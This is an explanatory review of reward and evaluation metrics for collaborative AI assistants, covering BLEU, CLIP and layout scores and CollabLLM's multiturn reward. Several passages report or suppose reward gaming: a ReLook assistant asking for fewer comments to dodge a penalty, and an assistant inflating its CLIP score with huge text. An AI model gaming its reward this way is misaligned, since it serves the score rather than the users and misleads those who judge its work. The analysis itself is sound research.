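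Scores after training are even harder to compare, because the assistants may have been trained with different rewards. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to training CollabLLM with an open-source reinforcement learning library, suggests giving BLEU a weight of 1 on the Medium data. Its example settings also give interactivity a weight of 1 and subtract 0.0001 for each token. A conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore has a penalty of 0.2, equal to 20 BLEU points if BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 1. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the total penalty for effort is at most 0.01. An assistant trained with the recipe's settings could end up with a lower BLEU simply because it learned to be brief.

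Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, provided that the articles, the simulated user and the scoring program stay the same. To compare studies, someone would have to rescore their final documents with one program and published settings. Scoring each target against an unrelated Medium article would also help, by providing a baseline. Any two English articles share words such as "the" and "of", so zero is not the right baseline, and readers can't tell from a score of 13.7 alone how far it is above chance.

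### Do people agree with the scores?

Researchers have long distrusted BLEU for open-ended writing. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which BLEU and similar measures agreed poorly with human judgements of translations, summaries, code and answers to questions. Earlier attempts to train models on BLEU with reinforcement learning also led to unstable training and worse text.

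Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem more directly, although with short replies instead of articles. Their assistant predicts what the user will say about a draft before showing it. They measured how well the predictions matched the real replies by word overlap and, because overlap rewards wording over content, also had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each prediction anticipated the substance. An assistant trained on predicting replies scored higher on both measures than one that wasn't, but the two measures gave different results for where the training had helped most. In writing, the trained assistant led by 21 points on word overlap and 9 on the model's rating. In mathematics, it led by 6 points on overlap and 17 on the rating. The model's rating can also be wrong, and the scales differ, but the size of a gain in overlap seems a poor guide to the size of the gain in content.

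Some evidence is kinder to overlap. In Faltings and colleagues' sentence game, BLEU and the human judges of meaning both favoured the interactive texts.

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on a larger scale. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. They discarded ties, along with requests and answers shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens, which left 889 requests. Since these have no correct answers attached, they had several language models write reference answers. They then measured how often the person had chosen the answer that BLEU scored as overlapping more with the references. Random guessing would match the person's choice half the time.

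| Method of choosing | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a weak model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

A reward model is a language model that has learned from human preferences to rate answers without a reference. Chang and colleagues also tested one with 27 billion parameters, and they report its agreement with people as 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another. BLEU with five references comes close to both models, even though it only counts words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when each had one reference from Claude, so BERTScore's use of embeddings brought no clear advantage here. The average of BLEU and a reward model's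 rating agreed with people more often than either did alone.

BLEU beats the rule of always choosing the longer answer by 9 points at best, which makes these results less impressive. The results also depend on which model writes the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.78) between this mismatch in length and BLEU's agreement with people. With a weak model's references, BLEU did worse than the length rule, which needs no reference.

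This is a problem when the targets are Medium articles. Some will be poorly written, and many will be much longer than an assistant's first draft. Neither BLEU's precisions nor its brevity penalty did well alone in the Chatbot Arena test, and a large difference in length makes one outweigh the other.

Chang and colleagues compared 18,219 requests by type and found that BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and programming. It did badly in mathematics, probably because two correct solutions can look quite different. The writing result is encouraging because writing is the task where BLEU is most needed for scoring against a hidden target. However, the answers were all short, so the result may not hold for articles of a thousand words.

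Several references help, but BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it occurs in any of them, so an essay that borrows a little from each of three plans could still score well. The proposal of several targets requires a score that favours essays that commit to one plan. To get that, a researcher would have to compute BLEU separately for each target and keep the highest score.

### BLEU as a training reward

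A score that agrees with people may still fail as a reward, because training pushes a model to exploit whatever the score doesn't measure. Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the reward. They started with 50,000 requests, mostly for writing, each with a reference answer. People wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. From these, they chose the 5,000 requests on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU.

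For training they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same request, here eight, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with the smaller reward model in this role, and also with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference answers directly. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the models on four benchmarks of general requests. The averages were:

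| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with the reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

The Llama model had gone through one round of supervised fine-tuning before the comparison. With random numbers as the reward, the larger Qwen model barely improved, to 35.3, and the smaller one fell to 25.8. The gains with BLEU therefore came from the score, not just from the training procedure.

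Chang and colleagues describe BLEU as on par with the reward model. That is fair for the larger Qwen model and for Llama, but the smaller Qwen model gained only about 60% as much with BLEU as with the reward model. BLEU can be up to 48 times faster to compute.

There was little evidence that training on one reference per request made a model dull. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the reward model. The model trained with BLEU also made more accurate factual claims than the others on two of three sets of questions, and matched the one trained with the reward model on the third. This measure checks whether the claims in an answer are accurate, but not whether they answer the question.

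In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without having seen any of the outputs before or knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, so the second judge preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The two agreed only fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the only two judges were co-authors who often disagreed, the evaluation can rule out a very large drop in quality but can't establish that the models are equal.

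After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references, so BLEU can't have been rewarding it. Chang and colleagues suspect that training amplified a habit from the model's earlier data. An extra word at the start of a long answer barely lowers its BLEU score, so the reward did little to discourage the habit.

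### A visible instruction and a hidden target

These results do not directly support using BLEU against a hidden article, because the assistant has different information in the two tasks. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, someone asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gives 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. An answer with the right figure and both headings gets a BLEU of 0.18, while one with several invented figures gets 0.10. BLEU ranks the better answer higher here because the instruction largely determines what a good answer contains, so a competent model could have written much of the reference without seeing it.

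A request for an essay on climate change leaves most of the essay open, so a draft can differ from the hidden article and be just as good. While overlap with a strong reference answer is evidence that a response is good, overlap with a hidden article is evidence that it resembles what one person had in mind. That resemblance is worth measuring if the aim is to find out whether the assistant understood the user. But Chang and colleagues' agreement figures don't show how well BLEU measures it, because none of the Chatbot Arena voters had in mind a finished article that BLEU compared the answers with.

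When the instruction is visible, a model can raise its BLEU score by following instructions better, which is the purpose of the training. If the target is hidden, the score may rise because the model understands the user better or only because it imitates Medium articles in general, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Comparing the result with the no-interaction baseline can help distinguish the two.

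The choice of training tasks would also work differently. Chang and colleagues got their best results by training on the requests with the lowest initial BLEU, where the model was presumably answering badly. If a researcher selected hidden articles this way, many would score low only because they are unusual. These are the articles on which the assistant most needs to consult the user, but also the ones where a summary or a few notes are most likely to omit what makes them unusual.

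## Scoring a web page by image similarity

In ColBench's design task, Zhou and colleagues compare pictures of the assistant's page and the hidden target page, not their code. Counting shared words makes even less sense for a web page than for an article, because two programmers can write very different HTML for the same page, and one changed line can turn the whole background black.

### From HTML to a number

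Scoring takes four steps:

1. The web browser Firefox reads the assistant's HTML and draws the page.
2. A program that controls the browser takes a screenshot.
3. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns the screenshot into a vector.
4. The program computes the cosine between this vector and the one for the target page's screenshot.

As a formula,

similarity score = cos(f(I), f(I*))

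where I is the screenshot of the final product, I* is the screenshot of the hidden target, and f is the part of CLIP that handles images. This is the same cosine that compares text embeddings.

The choice of photographs doesn't affect the score. Zhou and colleagues' data preparation instructions replace the web addresses in the reference pages, and the assistant has to use one stock photograph throughout. The score can reflect only a photograph's position and size, so an assistant can't learn from it how to pick a good one.

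### What CLIP learned

CLIP learned from millions of images on the internet and the texts that accompany them, as *UICopilot* (2025), a paper on generating code from page designs, explains. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each training step uses N images and their N captions, and the two networks learn to give an image and its own caption similar vectors. If uᵢ is the vector of image i and vⱼ the vector of caption j, training minimises

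L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [ exp(s·cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) ]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image i, and s is a scale that CLIP also learns. A second term of the same form uses the probability that CLIP assigns to the right image for each caption.

If one training step includes the home page of a bakery, a photograph of a dog and a map of Norway, CLIP only has to detect that the first image is a web page about bread to match it with "website of a small bakery". Whether the bakery opens at six or nine doesn't affect the loss, because the caption doesn't mention it. Training also never compares one image with another, so the similarity of two screenshots is a by-product of learning to match images with captions.

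*UICopilot* describes the cosine as an effective measure of how similar two images are, since the vectors capture what the images mean. That is a good reason to trust CLIP to tell a bakery's page from a law firm's, but a weaker reason to trust it to compare two versions of the same bakery's page, which mean much the same thing. According to the model card for OpenAI's *clip-vit-base-patch32*, the version used in ColBench, researchers should study what CLIP can do in a given context before deploying it there.

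### How much of the page is left

This version's technical name is ViT-B/32, where ViT stands for vision transformer, B for the base size and 32 for the width of a patch in pixels. The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel image and cuts it into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 square patches. Each patch becomes a vector that also encodes the patch's position. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, CLIP adds one more vector to represent the entire image. After several layers of processing, CLIP converts this added vector into the final one, which has 512 numbers by default.

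A page that is 1,280 pixels wide has to shrink by a factor of 1,280/224, or about 5.7. Ordinary text 16 pixels high ends up 2.8 pixels high, which is too small to read. If the page is square, only 3% of its pixels remain, and each patch covers about 183 by 183 pixels of the original, enough for seven lines of about twenty characters.

Most pages aren't square, so the result also depends on how the program makes them square. The README of ColBench's released code names the browser and the scoring script but doesn't state how the script resizes or crops screenshots. The choice matters a lot:

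- **Squashing the whole page into a square** keeps everything but distorts it. On a page 1,280 pixels wide and 2,560 high, text shrinks to 1.4 pixels in height.
- **CLIP's standard preparation** shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. The same page would lose its top and bottom quarters, including the navigation bar. On a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, text would stay 5 pixels high, but 280 pixels would disappear on each side, and a logo in the top left corner could go with them.

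In the second case, an assistant that put the navigation bar exactly where the user wanted it might get no reward for it. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should determine which case applies before interpreting a score.

A larger version of CLIP takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into 576 patches. Text 16 pixels high would shrink to 4.2 pixels, which is better but still hard to read. Another option is to compare the two screenshots tile by tile at full size. A square page would need 36 tiles instead of one image, and a paragraph that moved down slightly could land in a different tile and count as missing.

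### What the score can and can't register

The large features of a page remain visible after this shrinking. A dark background fills most of the 49 patches, and a photograph on the left occupies different patches from one on the right. CLIP should also detect the kind of page, since captions often describe that. Cream and white are harder to tell apart because few captions distinguish them.

A heading 64 pixels high is still 11 pixels high after shrinking, and CLIP can read large words in a picture. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI got it to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label that said "iPod" on the fruit. An assistant might therefore raise its score by writing "Bakery" in huge letters across the top of the page.

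Small text affects the score mainly through its colour and density. Wrong opening hours would change only one or two characters in one of the 49 patches. Grey stripes in place of paragraphs might score almost as well as real sentences. A customer would notice a button ten pixels out of line on the real page, but in the reduced image it is off by less than two pixels.

Some qualities of a page don't appear in a screenshot. A button that does nothing when clicked looks exactly like one that works, so a page full of broken buttons could score 1. So could a page whose layout breaks on a phone, since the program takes its screenshot at one window size. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the code is tidy or whether it includes the photo descriptions that software reads aloud to blind users.

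This also creates a mismatch with the simulated user, which compares the same two pages but can read at least some of their text. The simulated user may use a turn to point out a wrong phone number, but fixing the number hardly changes the score, so training does little to teach the assistant to act on that kind of complaint.

### Scoring text, position and colour separately

*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 484 real web pages. A model gets a screenshot of each page and has to write code that reproduces it, without any conversation. Si and colleagues score the result using CLIP and four more detailed measures. Before applying CLIP, they squash the screenshots into squares and paint over the text so that wording doesn't affect the CLIP score.

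For the other scores, a program finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs them by their wording. It then computes:

- **Block-match**, the area of all paired blocks divided by the area of all blocks on both pages. Suppose the heading and main paragraph cover 25% of each bakery page, but where the target has a line of opening hours covering 5%, the draft has a slogan of the same size. Block-match is then (25 + 25)/(30 + 30), or 0.83.
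- **Text**, twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by their total number of characters. "Opens at 6" and "Opens at 9" share nine of their ten characters and score 0.9, so this score is also lenient about wrong facts.
- **Position**, which is 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres of two paired blocks, whichever is larger, as a share of the page. A heading that moves sideways by 30% of the page's width scores 0.7.
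- **Colour**, which compares the colours of the text in paired blocks using a standard formula for how different two colours look to people.

None of these four scores measures the background or the photographs. If the target's background is cream and the draft's is black, only CLIP directly captures the difference.

Si and colleagues' results also show that CLIP scores fall in a narrow range in practice. The table gives some of their averages, multiplied by 100. "Direct" means that the model got only the screenshot and the instruction to reproduce it.

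| Model | Block-match | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| WebSight VLM-8B | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4V, direct | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, direct | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, direct | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| Idefics2-8B, after revising its own page | 12.3 | 78.4 |

The worst model reproduced almost none of the text blocks and still got a CLIP score of 78.4. LLaVA and Gemini got nearly the same CLIP score, although Gemini matched far more of the text. In one of the paper's examples, a revision that restored missing text to a page raised block-match from 0.48 to 1.00, but CLIP similarity only from 0.87 to 0.91.

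A score of 0.86, like the one for the imaginary bakery page at the start, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. If an unrelated or failed page typically scores S₀, a more informative number is

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

With S₀ = 0.78, a score of 0.86 becomes 0.36. This rescaling makes results easier to read but wouldn't improve training, because it doesn't change which of two pages scores higher. The assistant would still get almost no reward for restoring a missing paragraph.

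### Was CLIP the best metric in Design2Code?

Zhou and colleagues justify their choice of CLIP by stating that it was the best metric in Design2Code. Si and colleagues did compare their scores with human judgement. For each of 100 pages, five people looked at pairs of generated pages and chose the one more similar to the original, and the majority decided. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the winner from the differences between the two pages on all five scores. They used 435 comparisons to fit it and another 435 to test it. It predicted 79.9% of the test comparisons correctly, with these coefficients:

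| Score | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Block-match | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Text | −0.35 | 0.15 |

The researchers first put the scores on a common scale, so a larger coefficient means a stronger link with people's choices. CLIP comes third of five, so the statement in ColBench is wrong if it refers to this analysis. CLIP could still be a good choice, because each coefficient measures only what a score adds once the other four are known. If a program used only one score, CLIP might do better than position. The gap between their coefficients is also only about 1.4 times its standard error (treating the two estimates as independent), so it could be due to chance.

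In one comparison in the same paper, CLIP matched human rankings better than block-match did. People ranked WebSight VLM-8B above Design2Code-18B, a model that Si and colleagues had trained themselves. Design2Code-18B scored much higher on block-match, 78.5 to 55.9, but WebSight VLM-8B scored higher on CLIP, 87.6 to 85.8. CLIP matched human judgement less well in *DOne* (2026), a later paper on generating code from designs. A competing method, DCGen, had a reasonable CLIP score but got very low ratings from human evaluators, who penalised small visual defects heavily.

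These coefficients shouldn't be used directly as reward weights, because the one for text is negative and an assistant would be rewarded for getting the words wrong. Si and colleagues suspect that people comparing pages look at layout and colour and don't read closely, and they argue that human comparisons shouldn't be the only standard. The text still matters because people who use the page, such as a bakery's customers checking its opening hours, will eventually read it.

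More fundamentally, none of these scores reliably measures quality, because a page can be better designed than the original it is compared with. Si and colleagues also showed people the original page beside GPT-4V's version, without saying which was which, and asked which was better designed. People preferred GPT-4V's version in 64% of cases. If the originals were hidden targets, the assistant would lose reward for any improvement that made its page look different.

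### Measuring the overlap of layouts

For early drafts, even comparing blocks of text may be too strict, since the wording isn't settled yet. Li, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Sketch2Code*, therefore measure layout alone. Their benchmark uses the Design2Code pages, but the assistant gets a hand-drawn sketch instead of a screenshot. For each type of component, such as text blocks, images or buttons, the program computes the area where the components of the two pages overlap and divides it by the area that they cover together:

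IoU(c) = area(A′ ∩ A) / area(A′ ∪ A)

IoU stands for intersection over union. A is the area that components of type c cover on the target page, and A′ is the area they cover on the draft. The final score is a weighted average, in which types that cover more of the two pages count for more.

Suppose a photograph is 400 pixels wide and the assistant places it 100 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 300 pixels wide and the union 500, so the IoU is 0.6. A shift of 10 pixels gives 0.95, and a shift of 400 gives 0. IoU reflects position errors that CLIP may miss, but once the photograph no longer overlaps its correct position, the score is 0 however far away it is. IoU also doesn't measure colour or wording.

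People who compared pairs of drafts agreed with this score 69.2% of the time and with one another 65.8% of the time. A score can agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another if it captures what their judgements have in common. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47. If that kappa describes the same judgements, chance agreement was only about 35%, lower than the 50% of a coin toss, and the annotators probably had a third option such as a tie.

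The score did much better at ranking whole models. Across ten models, it explained 87% of the variation in how often people found a layout satisfactory. Training requires comparing two drafts of the same page, which is harder, so the 69.2% is the more relevant figure.

*Sketch2Code* also tests assistants in conversation with a simulated user that has the sketch, the target's screenshot and its code. In one version of the task, the simulated user comments on each draft, and in the other it answers the assistant's questions. The researchers evaluate the drafts by layout overlap and by the average of the five Design2Code scores, but they don't use these measures for training.

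Li, Zhang and Yang also had people check the simulated user, which is rarely done for the other systems. Its comments described the difference between the draft and the target accurately in 83.3% of cases. Its answers addressed the question in 93.3% of cases and were faithful to the target in 86.7%. If errors are independent, the chance that five comments in a row are accurate is 0.833⁵, or 40%. Some assistants would therefore score lower for doing what the user asked, even if the score measured similarity perfectly.

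The simulated comments were nevertheless about as useful as those from professional designers. Each one raised the average of the Design2Code scores by 1.41 percentage points, compared with 1.62 for a designer's comment. Designers wrote more about colour and style, and the simulated user wrote more about text. The gap was much larger for questions. A model's question lowered the average by 1.12 points, while a designer's raised it by 0.58. The benefit of a good question is therefore small but measurable with these scores.

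### Letting a model look for the differences

A program can also show both screenshots to a model that understands images and text and have it judge how alike they are, instead of compressing each page into a vector. *UI2Code^N* (2025) tests its page generator this way. OpenAI's o4-mini gives a score from 0 to 100, and anything above 80 counts as a success.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, trained a model specifically for this job. It compares a target image with a reproduction and lists each difference with its type, place and severity. If S is the sum of the severities for one reproduction and S_max is the largest such sum in the training batch, the reward is roughly

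r = (1 if the code produces an image, otherwise 0) + (1 − S/S_max)

The same reproduction can get different rewards in different batches because S_max is the value of S for the worst reproduction in the batch. If a reproduction has S = 4, the second part is 0.5 when S_max is 8 and 0.75 when S_max is 16. Wrong judgements are easier to find from the list of differences than from a cosine alone.

Liu and colleagues argue that rewards based on embeddings are too coarse, because image models such as CLIP and DINO learn to ignore small shifts that don't alter what a picture shows. One chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 to its target despite errors in the colour scale, the vertical axis and the positions of the bubbles. The researchers then trained models with each reward. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on charts and tables, and for VinciCoder-8B on vector graphics, which are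 drawings that consist of code for shapes. VinciCoder-8B had already learned to write such code.

| Task | Before | Trained with DINO | Trained with Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Tables | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Vector graphics | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

The argument holds for tables, where training with DINO did serious damage, but it is overstated for charts, where DINO achieved about three-quarters of the gain. Liu and colleagues think this is because tables depend on exact text and layout, while charts have more visual features that DINO can use. Web pages depend on exact text and layout but also have many visual features, so an assistant trained with an embedding reward may learn to reproduce a page's look while its text gets worse.

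The vector graphics results also show that one embedding can't be relied on to catch the faults of another. After training with DINO, the CLIP score rose from 92.5 to 92.7, while a pixel-level similarity score fell from 81.1 to 76.9. Liu and colleagues didn't train with CLIP or on web pages, so their results are a reason to run that experiment on ColBench but can't replace it.

Visual-ERM itself makes many mistakes. On a benchmark of 1,335 image pairs with expert-checked lists of differences, its strict F1 score was 42.1 out of 100, compared with 40.6 for the best general-purpose model tested. Visual-ERM needs a target and has not been used in a conversation with a user. Its written comments helped models revise their own charts, so it could also serve as a simulated user, but the user and the reward would then miss the same faults.

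### Which scores follow human judgement in conversation

The test closest to ColBench's situation uses pictures instead of web pages. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026), one model describes a target image to an image generator that can't see it. The describer then compares the result with the target and asks for corrections, for up to ten turns. The targets include charts, geometric figures and photographs.

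Three of the researchers rated the results from one pair of models. They scored how similar each picture was to the target and chose whether the first or the last picture was closer to it. Three language models did the same, while LipSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, only chose the closer picture. GPT-5.2's scores correlated best with the researchers' scores (0.56), though all three language models gave higher scores than the researchers did. GPT-5.2 also made the same choice as the researchers 60.9% of the time (kappa 0.22). LipSim and Claude each agreed with them 54.9% of the time, and Qwen3's agreement was no better than chance.

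Hakimov and colleagues conclude that such scores need correcting against human ratings before anyone uses them to set a standard. This seems right, but the human raters didn't agree much with each other either (their kappa was 0.29), so no judge could have done very well. The study doesn't show how CLIP compares with a language model, because the researchers excluded CLIP, DINO and two older measures from the start. Earlier work had found that all four diverge from human judgement.

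Comparing the first and last pictures is hard because both come from the same conversation and may differ only in details. The same problem arises with a training reward, which has to rank several attempts by one assistant at the same page. These attempts differ less than pages made by a strong model and a weak one.

### Scoring a page without a target

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not use a target. An assistant writes a page from a written request, and a large model that can process images acts as a critic. The critic receives the request, the code and three screenshots, taken when the page has loaded and one and two seconds later, so it can also judge animations. If any screenshot fails, the reward is zero. During training the assistant can revise the page using the critic's comments, but no user takes part.

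Like any judge without a target, this critic could rate the bakery's order form highly, but its rating can't reflect the owner's preference for a cream background unless the request mentions it. Training an assistant only on these ratings therefore wouldn't reward it for finding out what the owner prefers. To reward consultation, the critic would need information that the assistant lacks, such as a target or a private list of wishes.

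At first, the researchers subtracted reward during training when a revision was worse than the previous draft. The assistant learned to ask for comments less often, which avoided the penalty without making the pages better. The researchers then replaced the penalty with a rule that discards any revision that doesn't raise the score. A similar penalty in ColBench could do more harm, because showing a draft is the assistant's only way to find out what the user wants.

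In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred the trained model's page in 50, the untrained model's in 20, and saw no difference in 30. As evidence that its critic is reliable, *ReLook* cites an earlier benchmark, ArtifactsBench, in which models and human experts agreed over 90% of the time. That is far above GPT-5.2's 60.9% in the picture game, probably in part because the pages in ArtifactsBench differed more clearly in quality.

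| Score | Needs a target? | Used in conversation with a user? | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in ColBench | Yes | Yes, with a simulated user | Not tested separately |
| Five scores of Si and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but only later, in Sketch2Code | 79.9% of pairs, with all five combined |
| Layout overlap in Sketch2Code | Yes | Yes, with a simulated user | 69.2% of pairs |
| Visual-ERM | Yes | No | Not tested on preferences |
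| GPT-5.2 in the picture game | Yes | Yes, between two models | 60.9% of choices |
| Critic in ReLook | No | No | Over 90%, from ArtifactsBench |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the scores. For a system like ColBench, the easiest improvement would probably be to add block-match and position to CLIP. CLIP would cover the background and photographs, and the other two would lower the score more for missing or misplaced text. A wrong opening time in an otherwise matching block would directly affect only the text score, which would still be 0.9.

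Comparing screenshots, however finely, can't reveal buttons that don't work. A program has to click them and check what happens. Web-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *ReLook*, tests finished web projects this way. Such tests resemble ColBench's hidden tests for programming, and a page that works well would pass them even if it looked nothing like the target.

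## Training a writing assistant on the score

A clarifying question, such as "How long should it be?", contains no document for BLEU to compare with the hidden article. If a user asks for an article about a bakery and the assistant instead guesses, writing 300 words of generic praise for fresh bread, the draft will share at least a few phrases with the target. An assistant rewarded for the similarity of each separate reply would therefore learn to guess, even when one question would have led to a much better article.

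Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a programming conversation. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a complete program that also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. The other asks which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. Both get a task score of zero, because the first reply's program is wrong and the second reply doesn't include one. A language model rated the wrong program, which looked more complete, as more helpful than the questions.

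### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

CollabLLM postpones the scoring until the reply has had some effect:

1. The assistant writes several alternative replies to the same conversation.
2. After each reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue for up to two more turns. They do this three times, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the three continuations differ.
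3. A program scores each of the three conversations, including the document extracted from it.
4. The average of the three scores is the reward for the reply.

Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply and f a continuation, then

MR(m) = E_f [ R*(h, m, f) ]

where R* is the score of a whole conversation and E_f is the average over possible continuations, estimated here from three.

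In the bakery article example, with made-up numbers and BLEU as the only score, an immediate draft scores 0.28 and a question scores 0 because it contains no document. After two more turns, the three conversations that began with the draft end at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30, an average of 0.31. The three that began with the question end at 0.38, 0.41 and 0.35, an average of 0.38. The question gets the higher reward when the reward is based on these averages.

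Because the alternatives share the same history, any difference between their averages comes from the replies or from chance. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the reward as a causal estimate, in contrast to methods based only on which replies occurred in successful conversations. That is right for a reply's effect on the simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, but a person might have answered differently.

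The method requires a lot of computation. Scoring one reply takes up to 12 extra messages, across three continuations of two turns each, and the method compares several replies at every turn. The short window also limits what the assistant can learn. If it asks a question in each of three successive replies, the first question's window ends before any draft appears, so its document score is zero. The assistant can therefore learn to ask one or two questions before drafting, but the reward gives it little reason to ask many more.

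### The full reward

The score of a conversation t adds two terms to the similarity:

R*(t) = S(Extract(t), y_g) − min(λ × TokenCount(t), 1) + R_LLM(t)

The first term is BLEU for documents, and the second is a penalty for the text that the user has to read and write. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 for documents, so the penalty stops growing at 10,000 tokens, and to 0.0005 for mathematics and programming. They chose a lower value for documents because lengths vary so much that a higher penalty would often reach its limit, and any further text would then add no penalty.

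The third term is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how interactive the assistant was. The prompt that Wu and colleagues print for this judge has three levels, and the top one requires the assistant to be very engaging, ask all the relevant questions and address the user's needs clearly. The term therefore directly rewards asking questions, whether or not the answers improve the document.

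The weights also determine how much interactivity counts relative to similarity. If the lowest interactivity level counts as 0 and the highest as 1, moving up one level is worth 0.5, or 50 BLEU points. No plausible improvement in a draft's wording could be worth as much.

### From rewards to a trained assistant

Wu and colleagues used the reward in four ways, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model made by Meta.

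In the training conversations, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn. The reply with the highest reward became the "chosen" one and a lower-ranked one became the "rejected" one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The 500 writing conversations have 2,303 turns. The released data on Hugging Face has about 4,610 rows, which fits one chosen and one rejected reply per turn.

**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the chosen replies and ignores the rejected ones.

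**Offline DPO** (direct preference optimization) uses both. For a chosen reply a and a rejected reply b, it minimises

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here π(a) is the probability the assistant now gives to reply a, π₀(a) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when a becomes more probable relative to b than it was at the start. Only the ranking of the two replies matters, so a pair with rewards of 0.40 and 0.39 has the same influence as one with 0.40 and 0.10.

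**Online DPO** continues from the offline version, but the assistant now writes the competing replies itself and new simulated continuations decide between them.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) continues from the fine-tuned version and uses the size of the reward. It maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the amount by which a reply's reward exceeds what the training procedure expected, and ρ is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a good reply more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further benefit in that update. This prevents one lucky conversation from changing the assistant too much.

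With only three continuations per reply, luck may affect which reply is chosen. In the writing data, the chosen replies had an average reward of 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246, a gap of 0.066. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. If two replies were equally good and the scores of their continuations had a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of three would have a standard deviation of 0.058, and the higher average would exceed the lower by about 0.065. But the pairs can't be pure noise, because offline DPO changed the assistant's behaviour a great deal.

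### The results for documents

The table compares the four versions with the untrained model, with and without the prompt to be proactive.

| Assistant | BLEU | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Untrained, proactive prompt | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 2,210 | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 2,150 | 82 |
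| Online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 |

The prompt accounts for 2.8 of the 4.6 BLEU points that separate online DPO from the untrained model. It requires no training, and fine-tuning on 500 conversations added only 0.2 points more. PPO did better, gaining 3.5 points over the prompt. This doesn't show that PPO suits the task better than DPO, because the two started from different models and trained for different lengths of time.

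The 18.5% higher task performance that Wu and colleagues report in their abstract is the average of three relative gains by online DPO over the proactive prompt: 5.14% for documents, 18.2% for programming and 32.0% for mathematics. The mathematics gain is large mainly because the proactive prompt produced few right answers. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or eight more correct answers among 200 problems. For writing, the relevant gain is the 5.14% for documents, or 10% with PPO.

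Interactivity changed far more, doubling from 46 to 92 with online DPO. But the reward included a judge model's rating of interactivity, so this score should rise if training works at all. People who wrote documents with the trained assistant also found it more engaging than the untrained model, which suggests that the judge's rating reflects a real difference.

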